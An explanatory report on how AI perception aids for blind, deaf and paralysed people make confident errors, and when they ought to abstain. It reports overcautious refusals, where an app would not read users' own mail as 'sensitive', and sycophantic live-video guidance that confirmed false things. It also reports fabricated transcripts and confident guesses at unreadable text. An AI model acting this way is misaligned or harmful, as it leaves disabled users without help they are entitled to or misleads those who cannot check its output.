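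A high abstention rate in a test is weak evidence that a model will be careful when the stakes rise. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain below a stated confidence threshold. With the threshold at 75%, it answered only 1% of questions, but when Moon also told it to reply in a few words, it answered at least 93%. Developers of spoken assistants have good reason to ask for short replies, so a similar instruction could easily appear in a perception aid.

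Models have some internal threshold for declining to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, switched between answering and abstaining at about 39% confidence when it was given no threshold. That would be the right threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.63 points, but so small a penalty is hard to defend when the answer sets a dose or a robot's grip.

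An earlier test, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), varied the stakes from 8 points gained for a right answer and 1 lost for a wrong one to 1 gained and 8 lost. According to Moon, leading models refused more as the penalty grew, but did not reliably choose the option with the best expected score. They did better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

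Training a model with a penalty for errors has a larger effect than telling it about one. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed loss for a wrong answer. Raising the loss from 0 to 10 points cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. With a loss of 10 points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above about 91%. The model trained without a penalty was right on 88.6% of the questions it answered, so it would score about −0.25 per question under this rule. The model trained with the 10-point loss was right on 95.8% of its answers and would score about 0.35.

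Even when this caution worked, it left a third of the questions unanswered. In separate experiments on logic puzzles, the model learned to abstain on everything when the penalty was 20. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt gave, but it responded only weakly. A household robot that handles both cushions and knives would need a model that can adjust this way, or several models and a way to choose between them.

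Another option is to have software decide whether to use the model's answer. The software asks the model for an answer and a confidence figure, then compares the figure with the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that this improved the scores of all ten models they tested on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, but all ten still scored below zero. No threshold works well when a model's stated confidence is very far from its accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, stated an average confidence of 91%, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points.

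### What raises the cost in perception and control

An error does harm only if nobody catches it in time, so the relevant penalty is the harm of acting on the error multiplied by the chance that it goes uncaught.

Suppose that acting on a misread medicine label carries a penalty of 99 points, and catching the mistake carries none. A sighted user who glances at the box might catch nine mistakes in ten, so her average penalty is 9.9 points and her threshold is about 91%. A blind user with no other source catches none, so his threshold is 99%. If the model is 95% likely to be right, then under the rule it should answer her but not him. The catch rates are invented, but the reasoning applies wherever the user cannot check the facts independently.

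A model should also be more certain before it answers when no one will have time to check its output. A person reading a report can look up a doubtful figure before using it, but a pedestrian who hears that the road is clear may step off the kerb at once. A robot's motor commands can also come too fast for anyone to approve each one.

A mistake also does more harm when nobody can undo it. A speaker can repeat a sentence that the captions garbled, but a patient can't take back a tablet after swallowing it. The penalty for an error therefore depends on the action as well as on the model. A robot can turn its camera for a better view on weak confidence, because it loses only a second or two if the view is no better. It should require more confidence before closing its gripper on a wine glass.

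Errors also compound over a task. If a robot has a 99% chance of completing each step, and failures are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Suppose that completing the task earns 1 point and failing at any stage loses 9. The threshold for attempting the whole task is then a 90% chance of success, so this robot should decline the 20-step job, even though its chance of success at each step is well above 90%. It could accept a 10-step job, with a 90.4% chance of success, but not an 11-step one. For a 99% chance of completing all 20 steps, each step would need to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

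Real steps are rarely independent. A badly placed camera may cause several failures in the same run and none in most others, which makes the chance of a perfect run higher than 82%. A robot that detects a missed grasp can try again, so a failed step doesn't always ruin the task. But an early mistake can make later steps less reliable. If the robot picks up the wrong bottle, it may carry out every remaining step correctly but with the wrong contents.

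Stopping can become more dangerous once a task has begun. A robot that stops halfway through moving a pan of hot oil is left holding it over the floor, whereas the pan would have stayed on the stove if the robot had declined at the start. It therefore makes sense to settle doubts about the whole plan before the first movement.

### How good a check has to be

The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. An app has a 95% chance of reading a tablet's strength correctly, and a mistake that reaches the user costs 99 points. Acting on the reading without a check has an expected score of

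0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4.0

Now add a check, such as a barcode scan or a call to a pharmacist, that catches a share c of the wrong readings. The user acts on the rest. If a caught error counts as an abstention and scores 0, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × (1 − c) × L

A check that catches half the errors raises the score from −4.0 to about −1.5, which is still worse than abstaining, which scores zero. The check has to catch about 81% of the errors before acting beats abstaining. If it catches 90%, the score is about +0.46.

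The required catch rate depends heavily on how reliable the model is to begin with. The table keeps the penalty at 99.

| Chance the model is right | Score without a check | Share of errors the check must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −19 | 96% |
| 90% | −9 | 91% |
| 95% | −4 | 81% |
| 98% | −1 | 51% |
| 99% | 0 | 0% |

These shares refer to this particular model's errors. A second model working from the same blurred photo may catch far fewer of them than its results on a general test suggest. People's catch rates also have to be measured.

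The example leaves out false alarms, the burden of checking and the harm of withholding help. The first two make little difference here unless they are large. If the check wrongly blocks 10% of correct readings, the required catch rate rises from 81% to about 83%. Deducting a tenth of a point for each check has almost the same effect.

The harm of withholding help can change the decision. So far an abstention has scored zero, as if the user were no worse off without an answer. If every abstention instead scores −1, including those the check forces, the threshold for acting without a check falls from 99% to 98%, and the required catch rate drops to about 61%. If an abstention scores below −4, even giving the unchecked reading is better than abstaining. This could be true for a blind person who is alone and due to take a vital medicine. A rule that ignores this harm will too readily refuse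 the people who have the fewest alternatives.

The harm from an abstention depends on what happens next. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each logic puzzle to a model trained with a penalty of 10 for errors. If it declined, they passed the puzzle down a chain of models trained with penalties of 5, 2, 1 and finally 0, until one answered. The chain got 88.1% of the puzzles right, with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle. But the last model almost always answered, because it had trained with no penalty for errors. For a medicine label, the chain would have to end with a person who can read the box.

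## Visual descriptions for blind and low-vision people

Blind and low-vision people already use language models to learn much of what a sighted person would see at a glance, such as the contents of a letter, which tin is which or whether a shirt is clean. Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 106 people with visual impairments and found that 87% used AI for this sort of help or would consider it. The best-known phone apps are Microsoft's Seeing AI and Be My AI, from the volunteer service Be My Eyes. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 86 regular users of such tools. Of these, 29% used camera glasses from Ray-Ban and Meta. Nearly half (45%) would usually rely on AI to read a medication label, although several of the tools come with warnings against this.

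### From a photo to a spoken answer

In a typical app, the user takes a photo, and the app sends it to a model with an instruction that the developer wrote and the user never sees. A synthetic voice then reads the reply aloud. Researchers at Cornell University built one such app, VisionPal, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the hidden instruction, they asked for one sentence of useful information that left out anything obvious to a blind person. The user could then ask questions, and VisionPal sent each one to the model with the same photo and the whole conversation so far.

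A follow-up question about a photo gives the model no new visual evidence. If the photo cut off the dose on a medicine label, the model needs another photo to read it. A mistake in the first description also stays in the conversation, where later answers may build on it.

Camera glasses free the user's hands but otherwise work much the same way. With live video instead of a single photo, the system also has to track movement.

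### Two weeks of everyday use

The Cornell team, led by Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela, gave VisionPal to 20 people for two weeks each in late 2024 and reported the results in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. Thirteen were blind, seven had low vision, and all had used similar apps before. The researchers encouraged them to use VisionPal as they liked but told them not to base critical decisions on it alone.

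The participants produced 551 diary entries, each containing a photo, the app's description and any conversation that followed. They asked 626 questions in 375 of these entries. They rated their trust and satisfaction after most uses.

The researchers gave each first description a 3 if it had no hallucinations, a 2 if it had one, and a 1 if it had two or more. Of these descriptions, 91.8% scored 3. In an earlier diary study by the same group, which used a captioning system that predated large language models, only 32% of descriptions earned the top score.

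This scale penalises false details but not missing ones. A sentence that correctly identifies a box of tablets but omits their strength still scores 3. Participants used their questions to ask for missing details like this, and the app was much less reliable at supplying them.

To grade the answers, the researchers first judged whether each photo contained enough evidence to answer the question, which was true for 549 of the 626 questions. The other photos were too blurred or too close, or lacked the necessary context. Among the 549, an answer counted as partly correct if it was true but incomplete, and as partly incorrect if it mixed true and false information, such as cooking instructions with the wrong temperature. The headline error rate of 22.2% includes 79 wholly incorrect answers and 43 partly incorrect ones.

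| Result | All answerable questions (549) | Text and graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or partly correct | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| Incorrect or partly incorrect | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Declined to answer | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| Ignored the question, or technical failure | 4.0% | 6.4% |

These percentages include questions that received no answer. Of the 468 replies that attempted an answer, 26% contained false information. Among those about text and graphics, such as labels, the figure was 46%.

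If partly correct answers count as right and partly incorrect ones as wrong, the app's answers to the 549 questions do more good than harm only if the error penalty, L, is below about 2.8. For text and graphics the limit is about 1.2, so the harm from a wrong reading could be only slightly greater than the benefit of a right one. That may be the case when someone is reading a greeting card, but not when they are checking a medication dose. The calculation assumes that nobody catches the errors.

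Many of the errors were hard to catch. The app gave wrong medication doses, for example confusing 100 mg with 200 mg, and either would sound normal to someone who didn't already know the dose. When one participant asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese, the app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see some. Another participant got the wrong seat number on an aeroplane and discovered the mistake when it caused confusion during boarding.

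On average, participants rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. They scored trust at 1 or 2 in only 26 of the 446 completed surveys, typically because they had found an error by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. The ratings therefore depend partly on which errors participants noticed. They also don't directly measure trust in the follow-up answers, because each rating covered the whole entry, including a first description that was usually accurate.

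The same model did much worse at answering questions than at describing photos. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback favours plausible, helpful-sounding answers over admissions of doubt. The tasks also differed in difficulty. In a one-sentence description, the model can stick to whatever is easiest to make out, whereas a user's question may concern the smallest print on a packet. The study did not compare descriptions and answers on the same details, so it can't separate the effects of training from those of difficulty.

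### Blur, framing and small print

Photos taken by blind people are often blurred, badly framed or rotated, and tests built on photos by sighted people largely miss these flaws. Garg and colleagues measured the effect of such flaws using 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind people. They kept flawed photos only if at least three of five sighted crowdworkers had managed to describe them. Four researchers then checked every caption by hand and accepted only those that gave the right product, brand and variety.

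| Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws (729) | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw (460) | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws (670) | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The researchers could still identify every product in the set, so the photos contained enough information for a correct caption, but the models failed to extract it. Not every failure was a confident error, because a caption that only omitted the flavour also counted as wrong. Users in the survey reported missing information as the most frequent of five kinds of error and completely invented captions as the least frequent.

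Blur reduced accuracy the most, cutting the odds of a correct caption by 88% in the researchers' statistical model, compared with 84% for bad framing and 80% for rotation. A change in odds can look larger than the change in accuracy. For GPT-4.1, the fitted effect of blur alone is a fall from about 97% correct to about 82%. Accuracy was lower when image problems were combined, and GPT-4.1 identified only 57% of products in photos that were both blurred and rotated.

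Large lettering stays legible through blur better than small lettering, so a model may get the brand right and miss the variety. When part of a name is out of frame, the model often fills in the rest. GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly identified Tide Pods, a laundry detergent, from the fragments "Tid" and "DS". Molmo recognized the word "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk but named a different brand, Horizon Organic. The user hears an equally definite product name in both cases.

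Confusing similar products is especially risky because their packages may feel identical. One survey respondent recalled an app that identified tinned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. Another had heard an app give medicine names completely different from those on the packet. Another app mistook boots for food, an error that is much easier to catch.

Some older weaknesses have shrunk. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test in which Seeing AI and a wearable reader called OrCam read every word of flat print such as magazines, but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. In the product photos, GPT-4.1 correctly captioned 98.8% of flawless pictures with a rounded label. Captioning is easier than reading every word, since a few large words may identify a bottle, while the dose is on one particular line. The quality of the photo also often limits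 what can be read from medicine packaging. Garg and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 46% of 265 photos that blind people took of medication packages were legible.

Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and the two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these experiments used a model released in 2026, so the percentages should not be read as current error rates. A better model may well read blurred lettering that GPT-4.1 could not. It still can't read a digit that the camera did not record, so for those photos the important question is whether it declines to answer.

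### Questions the picture cannot answer

The diary study's error rates exclude the approximately 12% of participants' questions that could not be answered from the photo. The researchers noticed that when text was unreadable, VisionPal tended to give a confident-sounding answer instead of declining.

Karamolegkou and colleagues, at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University, tested this behaviour more directly. They evaluated 13 openly available models on five tasks chosen with the help of their survey: captioning photos, answering questions about photos, reading Braille, recognising objects in videos and answering questions about videos. For the video questions, they wrote 882 questions about 98 videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. Some questions were about an object's colour, shape or number, and others were about where things were. Another group, which the researchers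 call adversarial, was about things the video did not show, so the correct answer was that the video did not contain enough information.

Another language model graded each response on a three-point scale, and the researchers converted the grades to percentages. The seven models that accept video scored 56–78% on descriptive questions, 46–64% on spatial ones, and 8–18% on unanswerable ones. LLaVA-Video scored best on descriptive questions and worst on unanswerable ones, so a developer who chose a model by its descriptive score could end up with the one most prone to inventing descriptions.

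The researchers tried to reduce these errors by telling the models that they could express uncertainty, with limited success. Some models improved only a little on the unanswerable questions, while others began to express uncertainty on questions that could be answered from the video.

On the other tasks, the models had weaknesses that matter particularly to blind users. The models that accept video scored 52–70% on everyday objects but 21–44% on assistive items such as Braille displays. Only one of eight models could transcribe images of Braille to any useful degree. Training another of the eight, Llama 3.2, on Braille examples raised its transcription score from 8.5 to about 86 out of 100. For Braille, at least, the main obstacle seems to have been a lack of training examples.

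Language made a large difference too. When the researchers translated 500 questions about photos into 34 languages, the score of PaliGemma, the leading model in English, fell from 75.6% to 16.9%. Part of the drop came from the model answering in English when the question was in another language. The English score may also overstate the model's ability, because its training data included material from the same collection of photos. Two other models, examined more closely, both repeated an annotator's mistake from that collection, answering "blanket" for a photo of a blank CD. The researchers took this as a sign of memorisation.

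All 13 models were small, with at most 11 billion parameters, and dated from 2025 or earlier. Be My AI and similar services use much larger models. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often today's leading apps invent an answer. They are more relevant to apps that run a small model on the phone, which users may prefer for private photos.

### Directions, distances and live video

A description can name every object in a room correctly and still get their locations wrong. Participants in the diary study asked 21 questions about where something was, and about a third of the answers contained an error. One participant asked how to change the volume on a car stereo, and the app gave the wrong location for the button. A user can discover that mistake with little risk by feeling the dashboard, but the same kind of error about a kerb or a staircase could cause a fall.

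Live video lets the user move the camera and ask again at once. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) tested live video chat with eight blind or low-vision people in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*. The participants used the video mode that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT's voice feature in December 2024. They compared and located objects, identified landmarks and tried to find their way in unfamiliar places, indoors and outdoors. Two researchers accompanied each participant and stepped in when safety required it.

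ChatGPT did well when the scene was still and the answer was in view. When a participant with low vision held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa, ChatGPT picked the right one from the percentages on the labels. But it did not keep describing the scene as participants moved, so they had to ask repeatedly. It also gave inaccurate distances and positions, and its poor memory of what the camera had already shown led to wrong instructions.

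Some of the problems came from the conversation. ChatGPT sometimes asked participants to check something by eye, and it never fully adapted when they explained that they couldn't see it. It also tended to agree with them, which sometimes led it to confirm things that were false. Sycophancy, which researchers have mostly described in text conversations, therefore seems to carry over to live video. This is a serious fault in a visual guide because a person aiming a camera or searching for a door depends on asking questions such as "Is this it?", and a system biased towards "yes" answers them unreliably.

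The study had eight participants and did not count errors, so it can't show how often live guidance fails. The Copenhagen tests can't show this either because, as Hildebrandt notes, they did not cover real-time navigation or longer tasks under time pressure.

Evidence from dedicated navigation aids is also thin. Zandi and colleagues' review of 108 studies cites an earlier survey of 75 systems, of which roughly 60% were laboratory prototypes and none had reached the top three levels of a standard nine-level scale of technical readiness. Only 39% of the projects had involved blind or low-vision people in the initial design.

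Constant spoken guidance, even when accurate, can mask the traffic sounds and echoes that a blind pedestrian uses to judge what lies beyond the reach of the cane. The participants in Chang and colleagues' study treated ChatGPT as a supplement to their usual mobility skills. This also makes technical sense, because a camera may detect a low sign or branch that the cane would pass beneath.

### What users gain, and what a refusal costs

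Users have good reasons to accept tools that make mistakes. In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI. The users said it helped them understand their surroundings, take part in social situations and judge style, even though it sometimes described things that weren't there and misjudged people's age or gender.

Many uses in the diary study had low stakes and few convenient alternatives. A Paralympic athlete used VisionPal to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. A potter asked how his clay sculptures would look to a sighted person, and a man moving house used the app to identify his boxes. Another participant photographed the buttons above his aeroplane seat. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him start to understand the panel, and he thought this kind of access could be "really life-changing".

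Privacy is another reason some users prefer AI to human help. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 56% of users said they would usually rely on AI alone when personal privacy mattered most. One explained, "If I ask a human, someone will know." When safety mattered most, 54% leaned towards human help.

Refusals can take these benefits away. VisionPal declined to answer 59 questions that the researchers judged answerable from the photo. Of these, 28 were requests to read text, which it refused mostly because it classed the content as sensitive. It was inconsistent about this. One participant received a full transcription of a letter about his salary, while another could not get similar details read from his mail. A third accidentally got past the filter when a misspelling garbled his request to describe a man.

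These refusals did little to prevent confident errors, because the model still guessed at text it couldn't read. It also sometimes withheld text that it was able to read. A refusal meant to protect privacy may reduce it, because someone who wants to read a private letter would probably show it to another person instead.

Refusing to describe a poor photo is better justified, but the value of refusing depends on whether the user can take a better one. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 63% of users typically needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted, and nearly half needed two to four minutes. Only six of the 86 users felt very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough. Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object or barcode into view, but 27 of the 41 people who commented on this feature had mixed or negative experiences. One respondent wrote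 that "many of us have been blind since birth" and have no idea how to deal with photos.

Specific instructions can make a refusal much more useful. In Chang and colleagues' study, a participant who had been blind since birth asked ChatGPT to read a label. It asked him to angle the label to reduce the glare, rather than guessing at the text. When he said he wasn't sure how, it told him to tilt the label slightly away from the light. He did, and it read the label to him.

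## Speech transcription and speech decoded from the brain

The man with glare on his label could tilt it until the text was legible. Speech is harder to check again, because the speaker has usually moved on by the time the words reach a screen. Speech-to-text software has to choose some words even when the recording is poor, and its choice is partly based on what people usually say. Devices that decode speech from a paralysed person's brain work in much the same way, but from a signal that is harder to interpret than sound.

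### How a language prior fills in a weak signal

The classic method gives each candidate sentence a score and outputs the sentence with the highest one:

log P(signal | words) + λ log P(words)

The first term measures how well the signal fits the words, and the second is the language prior, weighted by λ (lambda). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a sentence scores well if it fits the signal and is something people tend to say.

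In an invented example, a nurse says "fifteen" in a noisy room. The signal favours "fifteen" over "fifty" by 0.6 to 0.4, but the earlier words in the sentence make "fifty" more likely, by 0.8 to 0.2. With λ = 1, the products are

fifteen: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

fifty: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

"Fifty" has 0.32 of the total of 0.44, or about 73%, so the decoder outputs "fifty", although the signal alone pointed to the right word, "fifteen". With λ below about 0.29, the decoder would output "fifteen". With λ = 2, it would still output "fifty", but with 91% confidence in the wrong word.

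Developers usually choose the λ that gives the fewest errors, but this doesn't guarantee sensible confidence. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, tested the effect on brain recordings of people listening to speech. Their decoder used three seconds of brain activity to identify which of 1,464 audio clips a person was hearing. A prior based on the preceding moments raised its accuracy from 44% to 59%. Zhang and Liu measured confidence as the gap between the two highest scores. Confidence seemed reliable by this measure, since a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 87% of the time.

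The result was different for answers that were wrong before they added the prior. When the right clip had started in 21st to 50th place, the answers that the prior corrected tended to have smaller gaps than the answers that stayed wrong. A corrected answer had the larger gap in only 39% of comparisons. This is because the right clip starts so far behind that it usually wins narrowly if it wins at all, while one wrong clip can beat another by a wide margin. In nearly half of the errors that remained, the right clip had started below 20th place.

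Zhang and Liu kept the signal's scores separate from the prior's scores when they estimated confidence. This let the decoder offer a short list of clips for 74.5% of the recordings, up from 56.7%, and in both cases 92% of the lists contained the right clip. The test was offline and used a fixed set of answers, so the percentages don't carry over to people trying to speak.

Many recognisers no longer have a separate λ to adjust. According to *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), most advanced systems are now *end-to-end*, meaning that a single model learns from recordings and their transcripts to convert sound directly to text. It learns the sounds of a language and its usual word patterns together, so nobody can simply reduce the weight of the prior.

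These recognisers still do much worse on unusual words. In tests on recordings of people reading aloud, *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) found that one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones. For 54% of the words it missed, at least one of two other recognisers transcribed the word correctly from the same recording, so bad audio can't be the whole explanation.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

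When a speaker pauses, the signal contains almost no evidence of words, and a speech recogniser may produce a whole sentence from its prior. Koenecke and colleagues studied this in Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. They used interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

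In 187 segments, or 1.4%, at least one transcript contained invented text. Each run produced roughly one invention per 15 minutes of audio. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second included instructions for dipping sticks in egg wash. Both transcripts got the speaker's actual words nearly right, so a reader could not tell from that part that the rest was invented.

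Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. In 19% the invented text was violent, sexual or based on stereotypes, in 13% it included made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and in 8% it included phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" or links to websites.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. Recordings of people with aphasia were 41% silence or background noise, compared with 15% for the others. A larger share of silence was associated with more invented text, even after controlling for aphasia, age and other factors.

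These rates are for Whisper in early 2023. When the researchers ran the 187 segments again that December, after an update, only 12 still resulted in invented text. The original count was probably too low, however, because the researchers looked for text that changed between runs and would have missed any invented sentence that was identical in both.

Services from five other companies produced no hallucinations on the same 187 segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favoured the other companies because the researchers had selected segments on which Whisper failed. More recent tests have found the same fault in other companies' models. The simplest test is to play a recogniser sounds that contain no speech, so that any text it produces is a hallucination.

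| Model | Clips without speech that produced text | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% | *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* |
| Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% | Aparin and colleagues |
| Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | 35.5% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| FunASR | 29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Seed-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |

The first figure comes from a 2025 experiment described in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The second, from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), is more than twice as high for the same model, so the choice of test sounds matters a great deal. The other four come from *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper.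 These percentages are more relevant to what a captioning system might display while a meeting room is quiet, and none of them measures how often captions of ordinary speech are wrong.

Some of the invented text is predictable. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the most common inventions, including polite acknowledgements, subtitle phrases and notes about applause, so that software can filter them out. Such a filter would catch "Thank you for watching!" but would miss less common inventions, such as the mixing bowl.

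Other repairs change the model itself. Aparin and colleagues found patterns in Whisper's internal activity that distinguish sounds likely to cause hallucinations. Shifting that activity cut the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no such loss. The model in *Whisper-Aware LLM* wrote text for only 4.5% of the noise clips in its developers' own test. Accurate transcription therefore does not require a high rate of hallucination.

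An unrepaired fault in Whisper can spread to other recognisers, because developers train them on its transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) gives Distil-Whisper and the Japanese model Kotoba-Whisper as examples. These models don't always inherit the fault in full, though. *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

### What a deaf reader can notice

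Someone who can't hear a speaker still has some ways to spot a bad caption. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which most readers would recognise as "orchestra violins". A phrase that keeps repeating is also easy to notice, as is a message thanking viewers in the middle of a hospital appointment. If the speaker is in view, the reader may notice text appearing while nobody's lips are moving. Many deaf people also lip-read or have some hearing, which can help them check captions. A puzzling reply from someone else in the room may also reveal that an earlier caption was wrong.

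These clues are much less useful when the wrong words make sense. "You can take these together" and "You can't take these together" differ by one short sound, and a pharmacist might say either. The caption looks the same whether the word "can" came from the audio or from the language model's prior. Omissions are even harder to detect because nothing in the caption marks where a sentence is missing.

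*Calm-Whisper* suggests that reviewers can recognise and remove most hallucinations that occur in speech. That is plausible for someone who has the recording and enough time, but a person following a live conversation usually has neither. Koenecke and colleagues are more worried about invented sentences, because a false quotation can permanently change what a reader thinks of the speaker, which an obvious mishearing rarely does.

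The usual measure of accuracy, *word error rate*, doesn't capture this difference. It is the number of words that a system substitutes, inserts or leaves out, divided by the number the speaker said. Writing "violence" for "violins" counts as one error, and so does dropping "not" from a medical instruction.

Live translation puts hearing people in a similar position. A listener who doesn't know the speaker's language can hear the voice but can't use it to check the translation. If the system transcribes the speech and then translates the text, the translation step may also turn an odd transcript into a natural sentence, removing the oddness that would have alerted a reader to the error.

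An error in a medical note may remain after everyone has forgotten the conversation. Koenecke and colleagues warn that an automated note could list drugs nobody prescribed. The doctor who was in the room may catch this if they read the note soon afterwards, but a colleague who opens it a year later has only the text, like someone reading a caption.

### From attempted speech to a sentence

*Speech brain-computer interfaces* decode speech from the brain. They are meant for people who can still think clearly and form sentences but cannot speak intelligibly, for example because of a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of everyday use. Its participant, T15, a man with ALS, used the device at home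 for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years.

Surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in the part of T15's brain that controls the movements of speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network reads the activity that the electrodes pick up from nearby nerve cells. Every 80 milliseconds, it estimates the probability of silence and of each of 39 *phonemes*, the basic sounds of English. Language models combine these estimates into likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, which appear on a screen as he tries to speak.

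When T15 finishes, the system processes the whole utterance again. It builds a set of candidate sentences from the phonemes and common word sequences, and a large language model then rescores them. T15 can correct the result, rate its accuracy, and have it read aloud in a synthetic voice that resembles his own from before the illness.

With the device, T15 averaged 56 words a minute, compared with fewer than seven when he used a head-controlled mouse or relied on people who could interpret his speech. He also kept a full-time job.

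Accuracy has improved quickly too. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) reported a word error rate of 23.8% for another person with ALS. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) reported 2.7% for T15, lower than the roughly 5% it cites for smartphone dictation. By the 2026 study, the decoder got 99.2% of words right when T15 repeated sentences from a screen.

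Accuracy was lower in everyday conversation. Of the 183,060 sentences T15 produced on his own, 53.3% were completely right at first. He corrected another 12.9%, rated 26.1% as mostly correct, and rated the remaining 8% or so as incorrect. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so at 99.2% accuracy per word, with independent errors, about 92% of them should have been perfect. For most of the study he used an earlier decoder, and he came to prefer mouthing words silently, which was less tiring but less accurate. He also counted a sentence as correct only if every word matched exactly, so "cat" did not match "cats".

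### Fluent sentences in the user's name

Some errors in T15's decoded sentences can't be detected without knowing what he meant. He marked "thank you and i will have this later" as having one wrong word, but nothing in the sentence shows which one. He rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. The sentence is odd, but T15 likes to joke, and a listener could easily believe he meant it.

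*Neural Spelling* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from a system that decodes letters from scalp electrodes. The intended sentence was about an advanced civilisation called the Ayar, but the decoder's output began "tvmg jijifizmhiog wnewn". When the researchers asked ChatGPT to guess the correct sentence, it returned a proverb-like one that began "Time is the most precious thing in life". The prompt offered no way to decline, and the researchers used the result to argue for training a model on each user's typical errors. The garbled string would have served the user better, because a reader could have seen that the device had failed and asked again.

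A fluent error is especially serious when the device speaks for someone, because the listener has no reason to doubt that the user chose the words. If a patient refuses a treatment and the decoder drops the word "not", the doctor may record consent. A patient who cannot speak may have to correct the mistake through the same decoder that made it.

A low word error rate doesn't show how much of a sentence came from the user's brain. *Decoding the decoder* (Olak, Boccato and Ferrante, 2026) compared systems trained on recordings of the same person.

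| System | Phoneme errors | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| Olak and colleagues, 2026 | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 15.3% | 5.8% |

Olak and colleagues' system decoded phonemes most accurately but made the most word errors. Li and colleagues' system decoded them slightly less accurately but made less than a third as many word errors, because it relied much more on language modelling. This greatly helps the user for most sentences, but it also means that two devices that decode brain signals equally well can differ greatly in how much of their output the language model fills in.

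The risk of confident errors is greatest when the brain signal is weakest. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) report in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that some systems that don't use implants score nearly as well on random noise as on real brain recordings. Developers can test for this by feeding the decoder noise and checking whether it still produces plausible sentences.

### Rare words carry more of the meaning

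*Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems* (Huang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examines a brain-to-text decoder with a word error rate of 4.2% and three ordinary speech recognisers. All four did substantially worse on infrequent words than on frequent ones, and errors on infrequent words changed the meaning more. In one example, "They worked to straighten out the misunderstanding" came out as "They worked street out the misunderstanding". *The Hidden Limitations of CTC in SOTA Brain-to-Text BCI Systems* (2025) reports an error rate three times as high for infrequent words as for frequent ones.

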